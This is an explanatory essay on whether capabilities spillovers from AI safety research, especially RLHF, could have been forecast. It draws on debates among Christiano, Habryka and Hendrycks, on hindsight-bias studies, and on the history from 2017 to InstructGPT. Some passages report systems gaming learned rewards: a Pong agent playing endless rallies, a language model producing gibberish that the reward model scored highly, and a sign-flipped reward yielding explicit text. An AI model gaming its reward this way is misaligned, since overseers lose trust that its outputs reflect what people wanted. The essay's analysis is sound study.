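# Could the capabilities spillovers of past AI safety research have been forecast?

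## What a capabilities spillover is, and what counts as having forecast one

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is work whose authors say it mainly aims to make AI systems safer, easier to control or better understood. Capabilities are what those systems can do, and how cheaply and usefully they can do it. A capabilities spillover is an advance in capabilities, or in the money and people devoted to them, that safety research has caused. Writers on AI risk often call this a "capabilities externality", the name that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, gave to gains in general ability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal.

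Many people in the field care about this because they think that more capable AI is more dangerous and that there is little time to prepare for it. On that view, safety research that brings powerful systems sooner offsets some of its own safety benefit. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of an online course book, tells safety researchers to watch for this. The word "spillover" doesn't imply that the effect is good or bad, though. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves think greater capabilities can help safety or harm it.

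Four kinds of research come up again and again in the argument.

Preference learning trains an AI system using people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written objective. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say the method is useful because people find it easier to recognise a good answer to a complicated request than to write one.

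Scaling studies measure how a model's error falls as it gets more parameters, data or computing power. A scaling law is the formula researchers fit to those measurements. They can use it to estimate how well a much larger model will do before anyone trains it, which is useful both to people who want warning of more capable models and to people who want to build them.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Harding and Kirk-Giannini lay out two safety reasons for it: watching a system's behaviour may not be enough if the system can deceive, and someone who knows which procedure a model is running can better predict and steer it.

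Capability measurement means testing what AI systems can do, including things their makers would prefer they couldn't do. For instance, the research organisation METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Researchers don't agree on what counts as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias and privacy, while many researchers in practice reserve the word "safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems. Both definitions depend on a project's purpose. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) instead defines safety research as work on goals that measurement can separate from general capability. That rule may be sensible for awarding grants, but it is useless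 for studying spillovers because it excludes most of them by definition. A project that raised capabilities a great deal would not count as safety research. The criterion therefore has to be a project's stated purpose, which outsiders can check more easily than its motives. The drawback is that a company's product work counts as safety research if the company labels it that way.

Even with a settled definition, safety and capabilities overlap in practice. An assistant that does what its user wants is less likely to do something the user would hate, and it is also a better product. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some researchers argue that it concerns only "aimability", meaning how readily someone can direct a system towards a goal, and does not change what the system can do. Ren and colleagues set out that distinction and the reply to it, which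 is that people prefer smarter models. If raters choose between answers that differ in competence, training a model on their choices partly trains it to be more competent.

They also took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary capability tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and extracted the single direction along which the models differed most. That direction accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position along it as its capabilities score. Then they checked how closely the ranking of models by that score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's conversation suits human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by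 this measure a preference benchmark tests capability about as much as an ordinary capability test does.

I̶t̶ is worth being careful about what follows from that.

A spillover requires that a given piece of alignment research made a model more capable. A correlation across models shows only that more capable models also tend to please people more. A side remark by Ren and colleagues is more useful to a forecaster. They found it hard to predict, before measuring, which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability.

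Some goals can be split into parts. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right) and honesty. Improving accuracy clearly improves capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

### Four routes

A spillover can happen when someone reuses a technique. For example, one team might invent a way of training models to follow instructions safely, and another team might use it to train a better coding assistant.

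A spillover can also happen when safety research makes a product sellable. The model may be no more capable than before, but a company that could not risk offering it to customers now can, and the revenue pays for the next model.

A third route is through ideas, as when a researcher reads an explanation of how part of a network works and designs a different network in response, without reusing the original code or methods.

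Finally, research can attract attention and money. A chart of steady improvement, published as a warning, may persuade an investor that the next model is worth funding.

One piece of work can take several of these routes at once. Reuse of a technique shows up in citations and technical reports, but inspiration may leave no record. This limits the remedy that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose, which is for researchers to test whether their method raises scores on standard measures of ability, such as accuracy at classifying images. Such a test can catch a technique that directly improves models, but an interpretability paper that changes no model would pass it even if readers used its ideas to build more capable models.

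### What would have happened anyway

Claiming that research caused an advance means comparing the world with one in which nobody did the research. The difference is the research's counterfactual effect, and for AI progress the natural way to measure it is by how many days or weeks sooner the advance happened. Carl Shulman, in an essay for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the example of Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder behind the high-yield wheat of the 1960s. Others would eventually have made Borlaug's discoveries, so Shulman credits him with bringing them forward by years. Even small shifts can matter a great deal. Shulman calculates from the 2009 death toll that ending malaria one day sooner would save 2,139 lives.

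Replaceability is the chance that others would have done the same work soon anyway. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method that makes a company's research 2% faster, and the company's own engineers would have found the method three months later. The team has given the company a 2% gain for about 90 days, or a little under two days of extra progress, even if every product the company later sells depends on the method. Now suppose the engineers were only 80% likely to find it in three months, and that otherwise nobody would have found it for two years. With a two-year delay, the gain is nearly 15 days. Weighting the two cases by their odds gives an expected effect of about 4.4 days, two thirds of which comes from the unlikely case. The effect depends mostly on how long the world might have gone without the method, and very little on how widely people used it.

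Replaceability is easy to overuse. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) argues that the organisation had overrated the idea, because when someone turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty. Research may likewise go undone where few people have the skills or the interest. Replaceability reduces credit for benefits as well as blame for harms. A researcher who says that others would soon have produced the commercial side of a method has to explain why they would not have produced the safety side too.

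### What a forecast can get right

Saying that someone should have seen a spillover coming can mean at least four things: that they should have predicted that it would occur, how it would come about, how large it would be, or when it would happen.

A forecast can be right that a spillover will occur but wrong about its kind, size or timing. Someone could predict that a training method will make chatbots more useful, but miss that its main effect will be a rush of investment. Someone else could foresee the investment but misjudge its size by a factor of a hundred, or expect it a decade too late. Predicting that some effect will occur is the easiest part, since almost any technique that works will find some use outside the project that produced it. A funder deciding whether to pay for research also needs at least a rough idea of the effect's size and timing.

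One test case is Hendrycks and Mazeika's June 2022 claim that modelling user preferences "can have predictable capabilities externalities", because users prefer smarter models. The claim gives a direction and a mechanism but no size or deadline for the effect, and the word "can" makes it nearly impossible to prove wrong. It was also partly a description of what was already happening, since they pointed to search engines and recommendation systems that already learned from people's choices. It deserves credit for the first level and some for the second.

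To count as a forecast, a statement must be dated, made before the outcome, and specific enough for someone to score it right or wrong. Probabilities qualify because, although one event cannot refute a 30% forecast, a reader can check the calibration of many such forecasts by seeing whether about 30% of the predicted events happened.

Even with a good written record, forecasts of spillovers are hard to judge for two reasons. First, nobody can observe the world in which the research did not happen, so nobody can directly score a forecast that a paper will speed up progress by a week. A reader can score only observable outcomes, such as whether a product used the method within two years or whether a second group published the same idea independently. Second, among many thousands of forum comments, someone will have predicted almost any given outcome, so a correct prediction found years later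 means little until the searcher has also counted the wrong ones.

The lack of a written forecast doesn't prove that nobody foresaw a spillover, because people who feared that a technique would speed up AI had a reason not to say so publicly.

### Hindsight bias

A forecast needs a written record, even when the people involved are alive and willing to say what they expected, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once it is known. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a literature of more than 800 papers, separates three levels of the bias. People misremember their own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"), see the outcome as inevitable ("It had to happen"), and believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). All three can occur in a single conversation about whether a spillover was obvious.

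The classic demonstration concerns the first level. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students in Israel to put probabilities on possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall or reconstruct their own figures, and then to say which events had occurred. About three quarters of the students tended to give higher figures than their original ones for events they believed had happened. The share was 67% among those asked within about two weeks and 84% among those asked three to six months after their predictions, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, an event that a student had originally put at 10% was recalled as about 58%.

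The effect was much weaker for events that the students believed had not happened. 57% of them remembered their figures as lower than they were, which is not clearly different from chance. If researchers' memories work the same way, more of them will come to remember predicting the spillovers that occurred, without becoming equally likely to forget predicting ones that did not. Scientists judging their own careers are in a very different position from students guessing about diplomacy, but they also have more at stake. Roese and Vohs list the wish to avoid blame among the motives that distort hindsight. In a dispute about spillovers, that wish could bias memories in either direction, since a critic looks better if the harm was obvious and the person who did the work looks better if it was not.

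Selective memory makes this worse. Roese and Vohs explain that knowing an outcome strengthens memories that fit it, while facts that pointed elsewhere stay out of mind. A tidy causal story also makes the outcome seem more inevitable. People can still learn from outcomes. Someone who has watched one safety technique spread into commercial products should raise their estimate that the next similar technique will spread too. But it is a mistake to assume that the higher estimate was already justified before the first technique spread, and to judge people by it.

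Economists have started to guard against the same problem by collecting predictions of a study's results before the study begins. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes a website for this, launched by Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt. Most past AI safety research has no such record, and the predictions that survive are scattered through papers, blog posts and comment threads.

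A forecast can be graded only if someone can find a record of it. The forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* said that the public shock at ChatGPT, and the rush to connect AI systems to the internet, seemed foreseeable, but raised the possibility that this was only hindsight bias. In reply, the researcher Kaj Sotala cited a 2015 paper and a 2018 book chapter, both of which had discussed the financial incentives to deploy ever more capable systems. Sotala also had "a distinct memory" of making a sharper version of the argument in online comments, but could not remember on which of three sites, and none of them had a good way to search for it. The comments may well have existed, and may even have been the better forecast, but only the paper and the chapter can be graded.

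## Four views on whether the spillovers were foreseeable

The argument about foreseeability intensified after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, which people working on AI safety had developed. Much of the argument took place in comment threads between people who knew each other, some of whom were defending or attacking their own past work. Four positions have emerged, the latest in the summer of 2026. They overlap, and a person can consistently hold parts of several.

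### Safety work removed obstacles to selling AI

*When is AI safety research harmful* argues that safety research can make a product sellable. Its example is a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, which would not be profitable until someone stopped it from killing them. The essay adds that people may deploy a very dangerous system even when they have correctly judged the risk to themselves, because most of the harm would fall on others.

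Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, applied this kind of reasoning to RLHF. Language models could already write fluent text before ChatGPT, but a company that offered one to the public risked having it say something offensive or embarrassing. Habryka thought this had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Without RLHF, developers could have reduced this risk by training a model on good conversations written by people, but he thought such data would have been much harder to produce and would have given developers less control over what the model refused to say. RLHF therefore removed a commercial bottleneck. Habryka also doubted that anyone else was about to remove it, because the only other company with a similar training system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. If he is right, someone who asked in 2020 what was stopping companies from selling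 language models could have predicted that RLHF would bring in a lot of money.

Habryka says this is more or less what happened. In January 2023, Habryka recalled arguing for two years that RLHF was pushing on commercial bottlenecks, and said that the people who thought the research was good mostly disagreed with that claim. Habryka also acknowledged that the details might be misremembered. Because this recollection came two months after ChatGPT's success, it needs support from something written earlier.

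Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF and was on the other side of the dispute, had described the mechanism earlier. In *AMA*, a public question session in spring 2021, someone asked Christiano to suppose that, a hundred years later, the research had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to say what had gone wrong. One of Christiano's five answers was that work described as alignment "significantly hastens the arrival of catastrophically risky AI". That could happen because developers need the techniques to build any AI with a big impact, or because the techniques promise to let developers benefit from AI and so encourage them to build and deploy more of it. But this answer came last in Christiano's list, which was in roughly descending order of plausibility. So people knew about the mechanism by 2021 but disagreed about how likely it was to matter.

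Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside also thought that researchers could foresee such effects. In 2022 they argued that researchers could make progress in more than a dozen lines of safety research without making AI generally more capable. They considered learning people's preferences about how to do a task, which is most of what RLHF does, risky because people prefer smarter models, a reason Hendrycks had already given with Mazeika.

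Hendrycks and Woodside agree with Habryka less than they seem to. They noted that safety is commercially valuable, since companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe, but called this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Habryka thought the commercial effect accounted for most of the damage. If he is right, Hendrycks and Woodside identified the right technique but played down the main way it did damage.

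### Safety researchers are a small share of the field

In the same 2021 session, Christiano argued that such worries were usually overblown. Even someone working full-time to advance AI would be a small part of that effort, and safety researchers weren't trying to advance it. Each safety researcher was a much larger part of the effort to make AI safe. The benefits of their work should therefore outweigh any accidental speed-up unless the work was nearly useless, and then its uselessness would be a better reason to stop than the speed-up.

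Christiano also doubted that people often change the world a great deal by accident, because doing so usually takes a lot of effort, and thought that people who expected large unintended harms from well-meant work were making "a huge quantitative error". Christiano was more sympathetic to the worry in biosecurity, where it seems easier to make things worse than better, and thought the calculation could also differ for people who tried to gain political power or undermine someone else's plans.

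In early 2023 Christiano made a rough estimate that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they should speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that adding 10% more people to capabilities research would probably speed it up by only about 3%, because the field is crowded and depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers should have a smaller effect because they have a different aim. Over ten years, a 1% speed-up would bring progress forward by about five weeks.

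Christiano applied this to RLHF in a January 2023 essay. He argued that the method would become more important to companies as models improved, but that this also made it more certain that someone would have developed it anyway. According to Habryka, Christiano had earlier argued that if RLHF were a commercial bottleneck, people who cared about making AI more capable would already have been working on it. Christiano's own summary of his earlier position was that others would definitely have done RLHF eventually, and that doing it early was valuable because harder safety work could then build on it.

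On this view, there was little to foresee. Someone reasoning this way in 2019 would have predicted that RLHF would have a small effect on the pace of AI. Christiano thinks that prediction was correct and guesses that the work brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. In Christiano's account, ChatGPT caused a sensation mainly because OpenAI gave the public a free and easy way to talk to a model far better than most people knew existed. The same surprise would have happened anyway, probably with OpenAI's next large model.

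*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano's essay, calls "others would do it soon" a dangerous argument. It warns that the downsides are much higher than they may appear and that a merely plausible case for advancing capabilities isn't enough. By that standard, a reader could accept Christiano's estimate as the most likely one and still think it too uncertain to act on. Also, if five groups each go ahead because the other four would have done the work, each can truthfully call its own contribution replaceable, even though together they caused all of the acceleration.

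The most direct reply to the small-share argument dates from 2021, when a commenter told Christiano that if safety researchers are broadly correct about AI, they must be "right about some important things" that the rest of the field has surprisingly wrong, so they might contribute as much as a much larger group of other researchers. The commenter thought Christiano's overall point still stood, but that he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everyone else in machine learning. A participant in a 2026 discussion identified the commenter as Beth Barnes, who founded METR after the 2021 exchange.

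Suppose safety researchers are 2% of the field. They account for 2% of capabilities progress if they contribute as much per head as everyone else, but 38% if each contributes thirty times as much as each of the others. Thirty is a made-up number, and a very high one for an average, but a headcount can't rule it out.

Christiano's history of RLHF gives the reply some support. Christiano wrote in an *AMA* that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and so weren't interested. That part of the field therefore wasn't crowded, so an extra researcher there could have had an unusually large effect. Christiano also named making RLHF more practical, and getting people at OpenAI excited about it, as one of two candidates for his most valuable work so far.

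None of this refutes the small-share argument, because a safety researcher could be years ahead of a field that would have caught up within months once there was money in it. But we can't infer how long the field would have taken from the number of safety researchers. Christiano allows for this. An estimate should start from the small share, but the details of a particular case can overturn that starting point.

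### Whether to avoid work that raises capabilities

Hendrycks and Christiano argued in early 2023 about what safety researchers should do. Christiano had written that avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. Hendrycks answered that plenty of safety research did not improve capabilities. His examples included making models resistant to deliberately misleading inputs, detecting hidden malicious behaviour, spotting unusual data, and getting models to report honestly what they represent internally.

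Christiano disputed much of the list. He argued that unreliability stops companies from using AI in many applications, so research that makes real systems more reliable also makes them more valuable. A company like Google has trouble deploying models that confidently state falsehoods, so progress on honesty could be worth a lot of money. Hendrycks replied that making a product more valuable is different from making a model more generally capable, and could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research.

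They were partly talking about different things. Christiano was counting usefulness and revenue, which a researcher who checks only test scores will miss.

The rest of the disagreement was about how to make decisions. Christiano wanted researchers to subtract the acceleration of capabilities, multiplied by some exchange rate, from the safety gain. He considered ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress better than one unit of safety progress with none. He complained that people who worried about side effects rarely offered plausible estimates of these quantities.

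Hendrycks agreed that the balance of safety against capabilities was what ultimately mattered, but didn't trust researchers to judge it case by case, because they are uncertain, work under competitive pressure, and have strong incentives to believe that the work they want to do is safe. Hendrycks therefore argued that a rule of minimizing measurable side effects should lead to better decisions. Hendrycks cited InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI's alignment team had trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and argued that this work had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier and sent many billions of dollars into AI. Hendrycks and Woodside had called commercial effects of this kind very small.

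Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained an extremely similar assistant long before and used it for research, with almost no publicity. If that comparison is fair, anyone forecasting RLHF's effects in 2019 would have had to predict a company's marketing decision three years later.

Another remark by Hendrycks counts against foreseeability. He said that what qualifies as safety work should depend on measured results, because results in deep learning can be so unintuitive and hard to predict. If research on misleading inputs became the best way to raise a model's general accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should move on to something else. That is reasonable advice for a researcher who already has results, but a funder has to choose which work to support before there are any.

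The two were closer on whether safety researchers should build bigger models just to study their dangers sooner. Christiano was fairly sympathetic to the view that they shouldn't. The acceleration in that case is deliberate and larger, and much of the research could wait until such models exist anyway.

### A few findings carry most of the impact

Interpretability researchers came to the problem by asking whether to publish their results. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in 2023 that most findings in their field would lead to no major advance in either safety or capabilities, while a few would have enormous effects. They compared this with the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most large language models have used since. Few other papers from that year mattered nearly as much.

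Hendrycks and Woodside had already given a reason to expect this pattern. When several independent factors add together, the results tend to cluster around an average. When the factors multiply, one weak factor makes the result small, and the rare cases in which all of them are strong produce far larger results than the rest. Spillovers plausibly depend on factors that multiply, because a finding has to be correct and useful, the right people have to notice it, it has to suit the hardware of the time, and someone has to spend money on it.

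Hobbhahn and Chan warned that someone who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless too. If one finding in a hundred seriously accelerates AI, five in a row will be harmless about 95% of the time. If the rate is one in ten, five in a row will still be harmless 59% of the time, so five harmless results are weak evidence about which rate is the true one. Hobbhahn and Chan also distrusted the record because interpretability might have done little for capabilities only because it was still too far behind the best models to be useful for anything, and its side effects might grow along with its benefits.

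Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help someone build more capable models. A result might also have indirect effects, such as attracting people who later work on capabilities or explaining something basic that somebody else builds on years afterwards. Nanda thought that trying to track these was too hard and too paralysing to be worthwhile. Nanda also thought that people new to the field worried far too much about spillovers, since an unsupervised first project was unlikely to produce good research, let alone a breakthrough in capabilities.

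The argument suggests that particular spillovers are hard to predict, but it doesn't rule out estimating the risk of a kind of research. An insurer can price fire cover without knowing which house will burn. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves rated basic insights into how networks work as more dangerous than tools for detecting what a model has learned, and further examples of a known finding as carrying very little risk. They also advised researchers to show work with high capabilities potential only to a few trusted people at first, which requires some ability to recognise such work.

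Still, rare and extreme outcomes are a serious problem even for someone who only wants to estimate the average. If one finding in a thousand causes most of the damage, a forecaster with a few hundred past cases may never have seen one, and the average of those cases would then be much too low.

Hobbhahn and Chan asked Stephen Casper for his opinion, and he thought interpretability might be the wrong thing to worry about. In his view, RLHF was already changing the world, and people were only then hurrying to work out whether it had been a good idea.

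### The effect ran through people and companies

The arguments so far mostly concern the effects of techniques and findings. In an online discussion in July and August 2026, one participant repeated the small-share argument, and another replied that it might have been plausible before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. The second participant said those two companies had produced a huge part of the past decade's progress in AI and had very close ties to safety researchers.

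When most machine learning researchers still thought human-level AI was too remote to discuss, many of the people who took it seriously were afraid of it. They were a small part of the field but a much larger part of the group willing to try to build it, and some of them helped create companies to do so. If that counts as capabilities work, the safety community did a very significant share of all capabilities work in the past decade. An estimate that covers only the effects of papers leaves this out.

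As one participant noted, the history fits the comment credited to Barnes fairly well. The comment gave a reason why safety researchers might have an influence out of proportion to their numbers, but it didn't say that the influence would come through founding companies, how large it would be, or when it would happen.

Christiano had accepted part of this argument by 2023, writing that the most plausible way safety-minded people had sped up AI was by helping to train large language models, especially GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. On this account, the field had persistently put too much effort into clever ideas and too little money into bigger networks, and people who cared about safety had helped to correct that mistake sooner. But Christiano didn't regard this as a side effect of safety research, because they were deliberately trying to make a big advance in capabilities.

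A project's stated purpose doesn't always show whether it is safety or capabilities work. If a company's founders say they are building powerful AI to make sure it goes well, the company has two purposes, and critics can reasonably disagree about which is the main one. Even if training GPT-3 was plainly capabilities work, OpenAI's founders may have gone into AI because of arguments that safety researchers had published. The spillover would then have come from those arguments and would be very hard to trace.

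Christiano's 2021 list of ways in which the research might have done harm included giving social cover to irresponsible projects that wanted to look as though they were contributing to alignment, but not colleagues starting a rival AI company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic that same year, and Christiano said in the same session that many of the people worth talking to at OpenAI had left. The omission is understandable, since the question was about Christiano's own research, but it illustrates how easily forecasters can miss such effects when they ask only about research.

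The argument about companies has a weak counterfactual. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, many of the same engineers would have worked elsewhere, and investors would have put their money into something else, possibly also in AI. Google, which had invented the transformer, at first chose not to scale up language models aggressively, and nobody knows how long it would have held back without a competitor.

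One participant in the 2026 discussion expected each new safety researcher to cause much less acceleration from now on, because leading AI companies already take human-level AI seriously. Another replied that many researchers talk about it only because doing so has become respectable, while the people who think for themselves about advanced AI still work out the plans that others follow. This participant gave the example of Anthropic, which had caught up from far behind partly because its staff took the idea of self-improving AI more seriously than their competitors did, and also thought Barnes was underestimating how much METR contributes to acceleration.

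### Where the views part

Some of this dispute is about what people said at the time. If Habryka and others warned before November 2022 that RLHF would make language models easier to sell, some of those warnings should survive in dated records, along with predictions that nothing much would happen.

Who forecast well depends on how much RLHF sped up AI progress. If it brought progress forward by days, Christiano's expectation was about right, and those who predicted a large acceleration were wrong despite ChatGPT's huge success. If it brought progress forward by many months, the small-share argument failed in the case that mattered most.

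Hendrycks and Woodside's advice depends on there being signals that a researcher could have used before starting work. A feature of RLHF that now looks like a warning could have been a useful signal only if it was missing from most of the safety research that never noticeably affected capabilities. Otherwise, a funder who relied on it would have turned down nearly everything.

Perhaps nobody can forecast the effects of research well enough for any of this to help. In that case the people who were right about RLHF may have been lucky, and Nanda's advice to stop tracing indirect effects looks sensible. Experiments on how well experts predict the results of studies can test part of this view, but not the part about OpenAI and Anthropic, where a forecaster would have had to predict what a few dozen people would do with their careers and who would fund them.

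## What people wrote about preference learning before ChatGPT

RLHF is meant for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. An engineer could try to define success from the robot's sensor readings, but the robot might then score well without doing what anyone wanted.

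Ordinary reinforcement learning needs such a score. A system tries things, receives a number (the reward) for what it does, and gradually changes to get more reward. A person could give the rewards instead, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch it all would be far too expensive. The 2017 team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, avoided most of this expense by using the reward model, which could provide rewards at almost no cost once people had judged a small fraction of the system's behaviour.

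### How choices become a reward

The reward model gives each sample of behaviour a number. People choose between pairs of samples, and researchers train the model so that the samples people chose tend to get higher numbers. Researchers can keep collecting choices as the system's behaviour changes. When the 2017 team instead collected all the choices at the start, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

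The link between the choices and the numbers is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward model's number for sample A, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two numbers. If they are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being the person's choice. That chance rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if A is two points ahead. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other in much the same way.

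The reward model's numbers are meaningless at first. For each choice in the data, researchers calculate an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to that choice. If r(A) is two points above r(B), the error is about 0.13 when the person chose A and about 2.13 when they chose B. Researchers then adjust the network to shrink the total error, which raises the numbers for the kinds of thing people choose and lowers them for the kinds they reject.

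Nothing in this procedure is specific to safety. It trains a system towards whatever the raters prefer.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The 2017 team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a true score, which the researchers hid from the system and used to measure its progress. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and took three to five seconds to choose the better clip in each pair. With 700 choices, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The games were harder, and even with 5,500 choices the results varied a lot from game to game. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level.

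The researchers then taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no score. It took 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that removing the need for a well-specified reward "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", and called their results a step towards practical applications. In the same introduction, they cited worries that AI systems might pursue the wrong objectives. They also calculated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage, so human feedback, which had looked like the obstacle, now cost about as much as the computing. This was published more than five years before ChatGPT. But machine learning researchers often say that their methods will be useful, and a reader in 2017 had no particular reason to believe this team over the others.

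Christiano wanted to move on to language models straight away. He later said that he had tried a prototype in mid-2017 on an older kind of network, and that it hadn't looked promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018, an estimate he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. His error suggests caution about forecasts of timing, since he was as well placed as anyone to make this one.

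Jan Leike, one of the 2017 team, also led work on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which set out a wider research programme. OpenAI's InstructGPT team later adopted its aim of training models to do what users intend, which a company selling an AI assistant would also want.

The language model version came out in September 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They asked people to pick the best of four pieces of text instead of the better of two, so the bottom of the formula had four terms. They also changed what the model was trying to maximise:

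R = r − β log(π/ρ)

In this formula, r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the model in training writes it, and ρ is the probability that the original model does. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model produced strings of gibberish that the reward model happened to score highly.

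Preference learning worked well for style and needed little human data. Raters preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

After training on 60,000 labels, the model produced summaries of Reddit posts that raters preferred to human-written ones 96% of the time. It had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which kept the summaries accurate and made them easy for hurried raters to check. A program that copied the first three sentences of each post did slightly better, so the 96% seems to reflect how raters did their job as much as how good the summaries were. Someone reading these results in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that the method was good for adjusting tone but far from ready for anything harder.

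One accident showed how general the method is. While the researchers were asleep, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce only such text, in fluent English, even when the opening was innocent.

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning rewards from people for language tasks was "important both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, they singled out dialogue, correctly identifying the application three years before ChatGPT. They reasoned that a conversation's purpose is hard to specify without asking the person in it, and that a model trained only on examples is more likely to go off course as the conversation gets longer. They also released code and some of their labels, which made it easier for others to try the method.

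A year later, much of the same team fixed the summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They went back to comparing two summaries at a time and worked closely with their raters. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). That figure is much lower than 96% but more believable. The model also beat much larger models that had only learned from examples, and it wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news. Stiennon and colleagues said they hoped the evidence would make machine learning researchers pay more attention to whether their training objectives produced the behaviour they wanted, in effect inviting the rest of the field to use the idea. Christiano later recalled that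 by this point the method seemed ready for production and that some of the team had begun applying it to OpenAI's products.

That work produced InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices, so this gathered data much faster than showing people two answers at a time. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings with the same formula as before and used it to train the imitating model further. Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions.

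Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was first given some examples of how to respond. The comparison favors InstructGPT a little, because most of the test requests were written for a model that follows instructions, and GPT-3 was trained only to continue text. But Ouyang and colleagues also tested requests that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, and raters still preferred InstructGPT.

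The extra training for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second.) OpenAI's customers would notice the resulting improvement more than they would a hundredfold increase in model size. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks their customers cared about, spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

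Standard tests would have missed much of this. At first RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several of them, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in, but InstructGPT still scored lower than GPT-3 on a few tests. Someone following Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to check whether a safety method raises scores on standard measures of ability would have concluded that RLHF didn't improve capabilities, or even that it reduced them. The standard tests mostly cover classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

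The team had a safety reason for wanting a low tax, since companies will be tempted to use an unaligned model if the aligned one is worse at its job. But a safety method that companies are happy to adopt is also likely to help their business, which is a problem for anyone worried about spillovers. The InstructGPT paper's discussion of broader impacts covers misuse and the concentration of power in the few organisations that can train large models, but not the possibility that the method would speed up AI development.

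### Warnings from outside the papers

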